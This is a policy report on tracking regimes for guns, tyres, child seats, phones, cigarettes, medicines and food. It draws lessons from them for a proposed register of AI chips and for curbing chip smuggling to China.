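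The same clauses bar ATF from making dealers count their stock, which is the obvious way to find guns that have left the shop without a sale record. That task therefore falls to ATF's inspectors, who carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025. Leaving out collectors, who hold about 50,000 of the 127,739 licences, that is roughly one inspection per licence every nine years. The most common violation was incomplete or late logs of guns received and sold, with 40,763 instances. Only 83 inspections led to a recommendation to revoke the licence.

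### How often a trace succeeds

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025 and counted 477,401 successful traces, or about 73%, though not every request is finished in the year it arrives. In 2024, it counted 464,325 successes in 614,995 traces, or 76%. It counted another 228,812 successes in the first half of fiscal 2026, which ended on March 31. ATF has also published a rate of 84% for 2021, but for that figure it treated a trace as complete once staff had confirmed the manufacturer or importer, even if they never found a buyer.

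Between 2000 and 2021, ATF could not complete about 1.7 million requests even by that looser standard. Half had a wrong or inadequate description of the gun. Another quarter were for guns made before the 1968 Act, and most of the rest were duplicates. Criminals also grind off serial numbers, which ATF tries to recover through a forensic programme.

The average trace took 9.3 days in 2025, while ATF aims for seven days in routine cases and 24 hours in urgent ones. *Optimizing Crime Gun Intelligence*, an undated Joyce Foundation presentation, gives a slower average of about 16 days and attributes this to outdated record-keeping. Most of the delay probably comes from queues and searches of scanned paper rather than from dealers. If 3.5 businesses each took their full 24 hours, they would account for less than four of the 9.3 days. ATF still had 47 million pages to process at the end of 2021.

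Urgent traces can be very fast. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the rifle he had left behind, and police arrested him within hours. ATF (2026) presents this and several similar cases as proof that tracing works. But urgent requests made up only about 1% of all trace requests between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). ATF says that traces help solve thousands of crimes a year, but it doesn't publish how many arrests depended on a trace, so the value of non-urgent traces is hard to judge.

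### Where the trail goes cold

The Highland Park gunman had bought the rifle himself, which is unusual. In 2004, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General cited an ATF estimate that fewer than 5% of the guns used in violent crime are used by their original buyer. The rest have usually passed through other hands. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep records, so the trace ends with the original buyer, who may say that he sold the gun for cash years ago or that it was stolen. The police then have to find the next owner by ordinary detective work.

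Half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 had been sold at least 1,293 days (about three and a half years) before police recovered them. If a shop takes in a used gun and resells it, a trace that starts with the manufacturer will still lead to the shop that first sold it. As a partial remedy, ATF requires some dealers to report the serial numbers of the used guns they take in, without customers' names. The rule applies to dealers with 25 or more guns traced to them in a year, counting only guns recovered within three years of sale. These reports help complete about 3% of traces.

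Some states keep their own records of gun sales, which can fill part of the gap, but these records are also incomplete. After a gunman killed 11 people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, police searched for his gun in California's system and found nothing. An ATF trace then identified him.

Traces reveal more about trafficking than about individual shootings. A buyer whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes within months of purchase is probably buying for other people, and investigators can see this pattern without knowing who held each gun between the sale and the crime. In Georgia, a dealer reported young men paying cash for rifles in bulk. Investigators traced about 116 guns, found more dealers and buyers, and eventually charged nine people with smuggling weapons to Mexico.

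### Tyres

A tyre has a batch code on its sidewall that identifies the factory and the week of manufacture. In the early 1970s the United States began requiring tyre dealers to send the manufacturer this code with each buyer's name and address, so that it could write to the buyer if it recalled the tyre.

Independent dealers disliked the paperwork, and many neglected it. From 1982, Congress required them only to write the tyre's code on a card and give it to the customer, who was supposed to fill in a name and address, add a stamp and post it. Shops owned by tyre manufacturers still had to register buyers themselves.

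This makes a fairly good natural experiment, because the rule changed for one group of shops and stayed the same for the other. If registration fell at the independents but held steady at the manufacturers' shops, the rule change would be the likely cause. Independents had registered far fewer tyres than the manufacturers' shops even while registration was compulsory, so a low rate after 1982 does not by itself show that the new rule failed. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to evaluate the cards and decide whether dealers should have to do more.

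The cards never produced anywhere close to a full list of buyers. In 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended requiring all dealers to register tyres at the time of sale. Later that year Congress told NHTSA to start writing a rule requiring independent sellers to record their customers again. The effect on recalls is harder to establish than the effect on registration, because tyres wear out. When a manufacturer recalls five-year-old tyres and few are returned, many of the rest may already have been scrapped.

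### Child seats

NHTSA measured the effect of registration on recalls more directly with child car seats. From March 1993, manufacturers had to attach a postage-paid registration card to every new seat for the parent to fill in and post. According to NHTSA, only one major manufacturer had supplied such cards before then.

Walz, in *Evaluation of child safety seat registration*, found that registration rose from 3% of seats before the rule to an average of 27% in 1996–2000. The share of recalled seats that owners had repaired rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. The scheme cost consumers about 43 cents per seat.

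These figures allow a rough estimate of how much registering raised an owner's chance of getting the repair. The estimate assumes that the gap in repair rates between registered and unregistered owners was the same in both periods, and that nothing else changed. In that case, a rise of 24 percentage points in registration produced a rise of 7.7 points in repairs, so registered owners were about 32 points more likely to get the repair. On this estimate, about 45% of registered owners and 13% of the others got it, so more than half of registered owners did not, even though the manufacturer could write to them.

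The cost looks modest on the same assumptions. If one seat in ten is eventually recalled, registering 100 seats costs $43 and leads to 0.77 extra repairs, at about $56 each. But the evaluation had no comparison group, because the rule covered all manufacturers at once. A few widely reported recalls or some easier repairs after 1993 could have raised the repair rate without any cards. Parents who post a card may also be those who would respond to recalls anyway.

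Return rates improved later. The child-safety charity Safe Kids (2015) found that 42% of families sent back the registration card. It also cited an NHTSA figure that dealers repair 75% of recalled cars. Car makers can get owners' addresses from state vehicle registers, which owners must keep up to date to drive legally. That probably explains part of the difference, although people also take more trouble over a car than over a child seat. There is no such register for second-hand child seats, so after a seat changes hands the manufacturer's letter goes to the wrong family.

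### Phones

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity). The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the individual phone, and the last is a check against typing errors. The IMEI is separate from the telephone number, which belongs to the SIM card. When a phone connects, the network can check its IMEI against a database and refuse service. This makes phones the nearest consumer precedent for proposals to give AI chips licences that must be renewed for the chips to keep running. However, because the network enforces the block, a blocked phone still takes photographs and works on Wi-Fi. A similar block might not stop a chip in a private data centre, which can work without anyone else's network.

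A government can use such a database as a block list, which stops a phone from working if someone has reported it, or as a permit list, which lets a phone work only if someone has registered it. Pakistan uses a permit list. India relies mainly on a block list for phones in use, although since 2023 manufacturers and importers have also had to register the IMEIs of new phones with the government.

In India, the owner of a stolen phone files a police report and enters the phone's IMEI on a government website. All Indian networks then block the phone. If someone tries it with a new SIM card, the network records the card's subscriber and the police get an alert. The system became available nationwide in May 2023. By December 2025, according to the telecommunications department, it had blocked about 4.2 million phones and traced 2.6 million, and the police had returned roughly 700,000 to their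 owners, about one in six of those blocked. The police still have to collect each traced phone, and an Indian block may have no effect on a stolen phone sold abroad.

These figures don't show whether fewer people steal phones. Reports of theft may rise because reporting has become worthwhile, and many of the phones were lost rather than stolen.

Pakistan's system, which took effect around the start of 2019, is mainly a way to stop smuggling and collect import duty. Phones that were already in use could stay on the networks. Importers have to register new ones, and a traveller who brings a phone home has 60 days to register it and pay the duty before the networks cut it off. The telecommunications regulator reports that legal imports rose from about 17 million phones in 2018 to 28 million in 2019. The increase was large and came soon after the change, so the system probably caused much of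 it. These figures cover only declared imports, though, and part of the increase must be phones that would previously have been smuggled in. By 2021 local factories were making more phones than Pakistan imported, but the government had also introduced tax breaks for local manufacturers in 2020.

Both systems accept whatever IMEI a phone sends. An IMEI contains no secret, and a technician with the right software can give a smuggled phone the IMEI of a registered one. Pakistani markets sell these "patched" phones. The same IMEI then appears on the network with two SIM cards, and the number alone doesn't show which phone is the original. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,500 phones with the same IMEI. Blocking that number would have disconnected all of them, including those bought in good faith.

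Pakistan dealt with existing duplicates by tying each copied IMEI to the telephone numbers already using it. Those users could keep using their phones, but the phones would not work with a different SIM card, which made them harder to resell. Both countries punish tampering with an IMEI with up to three years in prison.

The privacy objection is that the register connects a handset to a person. People in both countries have to prove their identity to buy a SIM card, so an official who can see which SIM cards a phone has used can follow its owner from one phone number to the next. The Indian government replies that the system exists to fight theft and fraud. Networks need to see the IMEI to block a stolen phone, but they don't need to keep long records of everyone else's phones.

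In late November 2025, India ordered manufacturers to install its phone-security app, Sanchar Saathi, on all new handsets. The app lets people report stolen phones and check whether an IMEI is genuine. Opposition politicians and digital-rights groups feared that the government could use it for surveillance. The communications minister said that the app was optional and that users could delete it, but the order required manufacturers to make sure that nobody could disable the app's functions. The government withdrew the requirement within a week, saying that enough people were installing the app voluntarily, but kept the IMEI block list.

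## How industry shapes labelling and tracking rules

Companies that must mark and record their products lobby over how they will do it. Their requests depend largely on whether they lose or gain when goods are lost or diverted. In the United States, food companies and drug makers have mostly asked for uniform rules, lower costs and later deadlines. The big cigarette companies, which can profit from smuggling, tried to supply the tracking system themselves.

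### The Codentify system

In the 1990s smugglers handled large quantities of genuine cigarettes. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites an estimate that a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market. The EU sued several manufacturers in an American court. In July 2004 Philip Morris International agreed to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years to settle. Its three main rivals, British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International and Imperial Tobacco, had signed similar agreements by 2010. The companies also had to put trackable codes on their products.

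Philip Morris applied for a patent on its own marking system, Codentify, in October 2004. Software calculated a 12-character code from details such as the production line and the time, and a machine on the line printed the code on each pack. An inspector could check whether a code was valid and learn when the factory had made the pack. But according to Tobacco Tactics' *Codentify*, the system did not keep the codes in a linked database or record where shipments went, so it could not show which wholesaler had diverted a pack. It also could not detect copied codes unless somebody kept a record of earlier checks.

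Codentify's main competitor was the tax stamp, a numbered sticker with security features such as holograms or fluorescent fibres. Specialist printers such as SICPA make the stamps for governments. In internal documents, the tobacco companies worried about the cost of stamps and about not controlling them.

In late 2010 Philip Morris licensed its tracking system, Codentify, to its three rivals for free. This gave all four companies a single alternative to offer governments, which had been negotiating a treaty on tobacco smuggling since 2008. The next year the companies set up the Digital Coding and Tracking Association in Zurich. In its brochure, the association promised governments full control but did not mention that the tobacco industry had developed and patented the system.

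The companies also planned to have outside firms sell Codentify. Gilmore and colleagues quote a 2010 document that calls for an "independent reputable organization", appointed by the government, to run the system. The companies had already picked two candidates, the Danish firm FractureCode and Siemens. A 2012 BAT email named FractureCode and the French technology company Atos. That year, Philip Morris gave Interpol, the international police organisation, €15 million to work with the Zurich association.

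### The Kenyan tender and the treaty

In 2012 Kenya's tax authority invited bids for tobacco tax stamps with tracking. BAT helped another firm, FractureCode, rather than bidding under its own name. BAT's emails show that it bought the tender documents for FractureCode, found a consultant to represent the firm at a question session and drafted a letter of protest about the tender for FractureCode to send. The Danish embassy met the tax authority on FractureCode's behalf and billed the firm for nine hours' work. It is unclear whether the embassy or the authority knew of BAT's involvement.

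SICPA won the contract at the end of 2012 and had its system running by March 2014. Between 2013 and 2015, according to Kenyan government figures, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% and tobacco tax revenue by 20%. Gilmore and colleagues cite this in favour of independent systems. The increases may support their case, but there was no comparison country, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. If they cover the same products, revenue per unit sold fell by about a fifth.

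In November 2012, shortly before Kenya's decision, governments adopted the treaty, which bars them from delegating tracking to the tobacco industry. BAT had prepared a 45-page campaign plan for the meeting, with Codentify as its preferred outcome. Under the ban, governments could use Codentify only if the industry no longer owned it. In June 2016 the Zurich association sold it to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. The EU ratified the treaty three weeks later.

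Three of Inexto's senior managers had helped invent Codentify, including its managing director, who had worked for Philip Morris for 14 years. Philip Morris called Inexto "fully independent" of the industry. The managing director later said that Inexto had rebuilt the system from scratch.

### How strong the evidence is

Gilmore and colleagues worked from leaked company documents, patent and trademark registers, and public information about the firms that promoted Codentify. The registers are their strongest evidence because anyone can check them. For example, the registers showed that Philip Morris still held the worldwide Codentify trademark rights four months after the sale to Inexto. In June 2018 the company told the *Guardian* that it had now assigned all of its Codentify trademarks to Inexto.

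The leaked documents need more caution, because many came from BAT and some of the claims come from Paul Hopkins, a former employee who took the company to an employment tribunal. The researchers also could not see the contracts between the tobacco companies and the firms that promoted Codentify. Tobacco Tactics offers little independent confirmation, because the researchers' own group at the University of Bath runs it.

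The researchers estimate that the big companies' own cigarettes make up about two thirds of the illicit market. In worldwide customs seizures, the share was 73% in 2011 and 69% in 2012. In British seizures, it was 72% in 2014 and 69% in 2016, although for 2016 the researchers reclassified two leading brands that the original report had counted as "cheap whites", which smaller firms make legally but sell mainly to smugglers. In KPMG's industry-funded surveys of the EU, the share was 58% in 2016, down from 89% in 2007. Seizures are not a random sample, since they depend on what customs officers look for, but even the industry's own figures show its cigarettes in the majority. Counterfeits, which the companies emphasised in public, usually made up less than a tenth.

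A genuine pack on the illicit market does not prove that its maker helped to smuggle it. The companies say they have robust supply-chain controls. Gilmore and colleagues reply that the volume of such packs is too large to explain without at least some negligence, and point to cases of oversupply. In 2014, for example, Britain fined BAT £650,000 for sending more tobacco to Belgium than the market there could absorb, though the fine later fell to £10,000. Companies had little incentive to supply less. Under the EU agreements, they had to pay when officials seized large quantities of their cigarettes, but between 2006 and 2012 these payments came to only 0.08% of the tax that governments lost to smuggling.

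A second leak seems to weaken the claim that Inexto was independent. *Tracking and tracing the tobacco industry*, by Gallagher, Gilmore and Eads, analyses the minutes of two meetings from October and November 2017. Senior managers from all four tobacco companies were meeting Inexto every month as an "Operational Management Committee". More than a year after the sale, they were still discussing how Inexto could become financially independent.

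### Writing the European rules

Europe's system for tracking cigarettes is based on the 2014 Tobacco Products Directive, which the industry fought hard. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* reports that Philip Morris alone employed more than 160 lobbyists and met individually with a third of the members of the European Parliament before the proposal reached them. The directive left much of the detail on tracking to the European Commission, which held a public consultation from July to November 2016.

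Of the 197 organisations that responded under their own names, at least 131 had financial links to the tobacco industry, and 29 of these did not disclose them. The linked group included 74 trade associations, and 103 of its members wanted the industry to run the system, while most of the others wanted a third party to do it. Thirty-eight respondents gave the same answers as Japan Tobacco International to all 22 multiple-choice questions. No respondent's answers matched those of Philip Morris or Imperial, which suggests that some of the 38 worked from a shared template and did not agree simply because they had similar interests.

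The industry did not get the system it wanted, despite the number of respondents linked to it. The Commission chose a mixed model that hardly anyone on either side had supported. But on a smaller point, the rules matched the industry's preference. Most respondents without known links to the industry wanted companies to report shipments in real time, while 100 of the linked respondents preferred once a day. The Commission gave companies 24 hours, by which time a lorry can be in another country.

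The Commission has since faced cruder tactics. In the final hours of its consultation on tobacco taxes, it received thousands of largely anonymous pro-industry responses, along with apparently fake ones in the names of public health experts, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*. The Commission did not say who was behind them.

The companies also tried a more technical way to gain control, asking the EU to adopt serial numbers from GS1, the barcode body. Under GS1's standards, brand owners generate the numbers for their own products, which here meant the cigarette makers. The request still sounded neutral because GS1 does not belong to the tobacco industry. Gallagher and colleagues found in the leaked minutes that Inexto had worked out the detailed proposal. In November 2017 the Commission ruled out any reference to GS1 standards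 in the regulations, because they would have let manufacturers issue their own codes. Issuers appointed by each government do that job instead.

The companies kept several other roles. Each manufacturer chooses and pays the firm that stores its data, and proposes and pays the auditor who checks that firm, although the Commission has to approve both. Manufacturers also arrange to have the anti-tampering devices installed in their factories. Seven of the first eight storage providers the Commission approved had done business with the tobacco industry before, though their links to it varied considerably. Four of the seven were subsidiaries of Atos, which had helped to develop Codentify, whereas IBM's connections included a research programme it had run with Philip Morris.

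Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the EU probably breaches the treaty, which requires each government to control its own system. The Commission replied in 2019 that the system fully complies. The Commission can inspect all the data and reject any provider, so companies cannot choose providers freely. The International Tax Stamp Association challenged the rules at the EU's court, which dismissed the case in May 2019, and the association appealed. The association's interest was partly commercial too, since a system under direct government control would probably use more tax stamps.

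### One federal law for medicines

American drug makers and wholesalers supported a national tracing law partly to avoid following a different one in each state. California had ordered electronic records for individual packs, with deadlines running from 2015 for manufacturers to 2017 for pharmacies. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 overrode state tracing laws and set its own deadline for pack-level tracing in November 2023. A single standard makes sense for a wholesaler that ships to every state, but the companies also gained at least six years. When the federal deadline was delayed, no state could enforce its own tracing law in the meantime.

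After FDA's first one-year postponement, to November 2024, companies warned at listening sessions that the new deadline would also put patients' access to medicines at risk, according to National Law Review's *Exemptions from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. FDA then staggered the deadlines, starting with manufacturers and ending with pharmacies. RXinsider's *What's The BUZZ?*, a trade newsletter, reports that the industry had pushed persistently for staggered deadlines. The order makes practical sense because a pharmacy cannot properly test its software until its supplier sends it accurate records.

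FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (2024) explains that the agency gave companies extra time because many records still arrived with missing or wrong data, even though most companies had set up electronic connections. Correcting these records could delay shipments, including medicines already in short supply. If one pack in 200 came without a usable record, a wholesaler handling a million packs a month would have to set aside 5,000 of them, nearly all genuine. FDA limited the extra time to companies that had connected their systems to their trading partners', or could document that they had tried.

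Those deadlines have now passed, but FDA has given small pharmacies another extension. *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* moves their deadline from November 27, 2026, to November 27, 2027. The exemption covers a pharmacy if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. FDA says it needs the year to finish a study of small pharmacies, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered its survey, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the independent pharmacists' association.

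During the exemption, small pharmacies still have to buy from authorised suppliers, investigate suspect medicines and keep or have access to transaction records. Mondaq's *FDA Extends DSCSA Exemption For Small Pharmacies Through November 27, 2027* warns them not to stop preparing during the extra year. Someone selling counterfeits with forged papers will probably prefer these pharmacies, because they do not yet have to receive an electronic record for each pack.

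### Postponing the food rule

The food industry has delayed its tracking rule for longer. Congress ordered the rule more than 17 years before the current deadline of July 2028, and FDA took nearly 12 of those years to publish the final version. National Law Review reported that the latest postponement came after the industry complained that it needed more time.

FDA has also been narrowing the rule. In February 2026 it exempted certain cottage cheeses and announced quarterly meetings where companies can raise practical problems, according to National Law Review's *FDA Announces New Guidance and Exemptions Under Food Traceability Rule* (2026). Congress had ordered these meetings in a spending law. According to DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026), FDA proposed in October to exempt more small restaurants and shops, arguing that this would keep the rule's intended health benefits.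 It took comments on the proposal until November 23.

FDA also scheduled a meeting for November 6 on possible changes to the tracing of individual lots. Written comments are due on December 6, 2026, according to *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026). The lot-code requirement could therefore still change, and it may be weakened as well as delayed.

Consumer groups have tried to reverse the delay. In August, during the *Cyclospora* outbreak, the Safe Food Coalition wrote to Senate majority leader John Thune asking Congress to bring the rule back (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). Congress had not done so by early December.

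Some food companies would benefit from faster tracing. National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026) reports that during past romaine lettuce investigations, growers and distributors unconnected to the outbreak had to hold stock or suspend shipments until the source could be identified. But a company has to pay for record-keeping all the time and may never be affected by an outbreak, which helps explain why the industry pushes harder to delay tracing rules than to speed up tracing.

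### Five levers

Lobbying over these rules focuses on five questions: who owns the standard and issues the codes, who holds the data, who pays the auditor, which products or firms are exempt, and when the duties start. Much of the argument over AI chips is about the same questions.

| Lever | EU cigarettes | US medicines | US food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Issuers that governments appoint | Manufacturer | Usually the first packer, then any processor |
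| Data | Contractors that manufacturers choose, with a central copy | Each firm | Each firm |
| Audit | Auditors that manufacturers propose and pay | FDA and state inspectors | FDA, with help from states |
| Exemptions | Sales to smokers; until 2024, products such as cigars | Small pharmacies, from some duties until November 2027 | Many small farms, restaurants and shops |
| Start | May 2019 for cigarettes | Originally November 2023; in practice 2025 to 2027 | Originally January 2026; now July 2028 |

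Who controls the codes matters most when a company may want to hide what it sells, as a cigarette maker might. A lettuce packer has less to gain from hiding its sales. Once it ships a case, its customers have records with the same lot code, so changing its own records later would create a visible mismatch.

The EU judges a contractor's independence mainly by the share of its turnover that comes from the tobacco sector, which must be below 10% at first and below 20% later. A percentage limit favours large contractors. Under the 10% limit, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could earn €90 million a year from tobacco firms and still qualify, while a specialist with a turnover of €5 million would fail if it earned €500,000 from them. Gallagher and colleagues would exclude any firm that helped to develop or install Codentify.

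An auditor that was approved at the start still has a reason to please its client. If a manufacturer pays an auditor €200,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another five years, a harsh report puts €1 million of the auditor's income at risk. Regulators could instead collect a fee from manufacturers and hire the auditor themselves, so the industry would still pay for audits but would no longer choose who does them.

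The effect of an exemption depends on where in the supply chain it applies. If an outbreak reaches 20 restaurants and ten are exempt, investigators can still compare records from the other ten. If it reaches two and both are exempt, they may have to rely on invoices and the owners' memories to find the supplier. Exempting a few large packers would do more damage, because each one supplies many buyers.

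Repeated delays to start dates change how companies behave. A company that bought its software early has paid for years of a system that nobody required, while one that waited has saved money and may expect waiting to save money again. In 2024, FDA reduced this advantage by offering extra time only to companies that had begun work to comply. Congress put no such condition on the food delay, so companies that had done nothing received the same extra 30 months as those that were ready.

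### What the companies get right, and which safeguards have held

Manufacturers know practical constraints that officials do not. A code has to go onto each pack without slowing the machine, survive handling, and work with the software of hundreds of customers. A regulator who designs the system without manufacturers is likely to produce one that fails in the factory. Drug companies had a good case for delay in 2024, because their data errors could have stopped genuine medicines from reaching patients. The food industry can cite the poor result of FDA's 2026 test with volunteer companies to support delay, but critics can use the same result to argue that companies have prepared slowly because the deadline keeps moving.

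The industry's claims about cost are harder to assess. In the EU's consultation, 110 of the 131 respondents with links to the tobacco industry said a system run by the industry would be cheaper than one run by a third party. Half of the respondents without known links gave no opinion, and about a quarter thought the third party would be cheaper. Even if the industry were right, the comparison leaves out the tax a government loses when a system misses smuggling, which can be far more than the cheaper system saves.

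Companies can give technical advice without running the system. Kenya awarded its contract to SICPA despite BAT's efforts, and the Commission stopped manufacturers from issuing codes after hearing their arguments. The treaty's ban on delegation helped in both the negotiations and the drafting of the EU rules by giving officials a legal reason to refuse an offer that might otherwise have looked generous. The Commission's own copy of the tracking data is another protection, since a manufacturer cannot quietly alter it.

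Rules on disclosure have worked less well. More than a fifth of the industry-linked organisations in the 2016 consultation did not reveal their links, and researchers needed leaks and searches of patent registers to trace the ownership of Codentify. Few governments will repeat that work for every bidder. Gilmore and colleagues therefore recommend that governments reject any tracking system based on technology that a tobacco company owns or used to own, without checking whether the present owner is independent. This rule would sometimes exclude a competent supplier, but it is much easier to apply. It may matter most outside Europe. Gallagher and colleagues cite evidence that the industry has tried to get wording from the EU directive into the tracking rules of West African countries.

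## A register of AI chips

A register of AI chips would list every chip, its holder and each change of holder. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who had a chip after export. Smugglers have used this gap to supply chips to China, and most people who propose a register want to close it.

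### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but other companies make them. A factory in Taiwan, usually one of TSMC's, prints many copies of the chip on a silicon wafer. Another plant cuts the wafer into bare chips, called dies, and packages each die with memory. A server maker installs the finished chips, often eight to a server. The server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre.

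Each of these sales gives smugglers an opening, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Much of the chain also lies abroad, where American investigators have trouble intervening.

Wafers and dies could go missing before anyone builds them into servers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that more companies can cut and package chips than can make the wafers, so he recommends secure transport between the plants. If a batch disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The largest known cases of chips going missing, though, involve finished servers.

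In one case, the diversion allegedly began inside the server maker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment against a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors say the men got a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth was sent this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

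The group allegedly filled the buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers to deceive the server maker's own compliance staff. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, which is not a defendant. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The charges against the other two remain unproven.

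Other schemes relied on false paperwork. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips, bought for about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

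A data centre can also be a temporary stop for chips being smuggled. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors had seen them, he shipped them to China.

Some chips are sold inside the United States before they go abroad, so a register that recorded chips only from the point of export would leave out their first owner. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that CBS News found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Such deals are not necessarily illegal.

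BIS uses trade and licence data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers to look for diversion. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These methods find smugglers, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the current administration has charged 17 people in six investigations.

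### What trade records show

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found further signs of diversion in public records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, slightly less than the price of one server in the Lui case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts.

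These numbers are tiny compared with the $2.5 billion in an indictment. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so it would miss a shipment that a smuggler had labeled "computer parts". Its findings are better evidence of smuggling routes than of the amounts smuggled.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because an exporter who lies to Malaysian customs may have no reason to lie to Chinese customs. Legal sales of Malaysian-made servers through a third country, such as Singapore, could also explain it, because import statistics usually go by where a product was made and export statistics by where it is going next.

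### How many chips reach China

In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described the smuggling as limited but likely to grow, and it grew quickly. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites journalists who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network had evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

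Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The 660,000 figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

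Epoch AI reached it by two methods. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Indictments and news reports allege the smuggling of about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has been publicly reported, with 25% as the middle value. If every allegation were true, the total smuggled would be about 350,000 if 80% had been reported and 2.8 million if 10% had. Epoch AI then discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and this method gives a middle estimate of 530,000.

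The second method starts with the sellers in China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through such sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the ends of these ranges gives anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000. If 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers of this kind, the total is about 146,000. Over both years, this method gives a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

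CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave figures claimed an average of 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. That implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

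These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI took its figures for sellers largely from CNAS, and a third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS number. The 25% detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

Two companies also account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. One is Supermicro's buyer, and the other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating but have not charged. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because Megaspeed accounts for two fifths of the alleged total and Epoch AI's own model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. Given the indictments, a small total still seems unlikely.

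The profits help explain why smugglers take the risk. One broker's roughly 2,000 chips cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for about $103 million. If BIS valued the deal at $50 million, the largest administrative fine would be $100 million, and the fine alone would deter the broker only if the chance of punishment exceeded 53%. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that only a quarter of smuggling is even detected. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but only for people the police can reach. One of the three men in the Supermicro case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

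### Who would report, and to whom

Proposals for a register differ mainly in how much of the world they cover. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments keep a directory of chip owners. Monitors at chip factories would establish how many chips exist, and each chip's holder would be recorded at every step until the chip reached its final owner. That owner would report later sales and damage.

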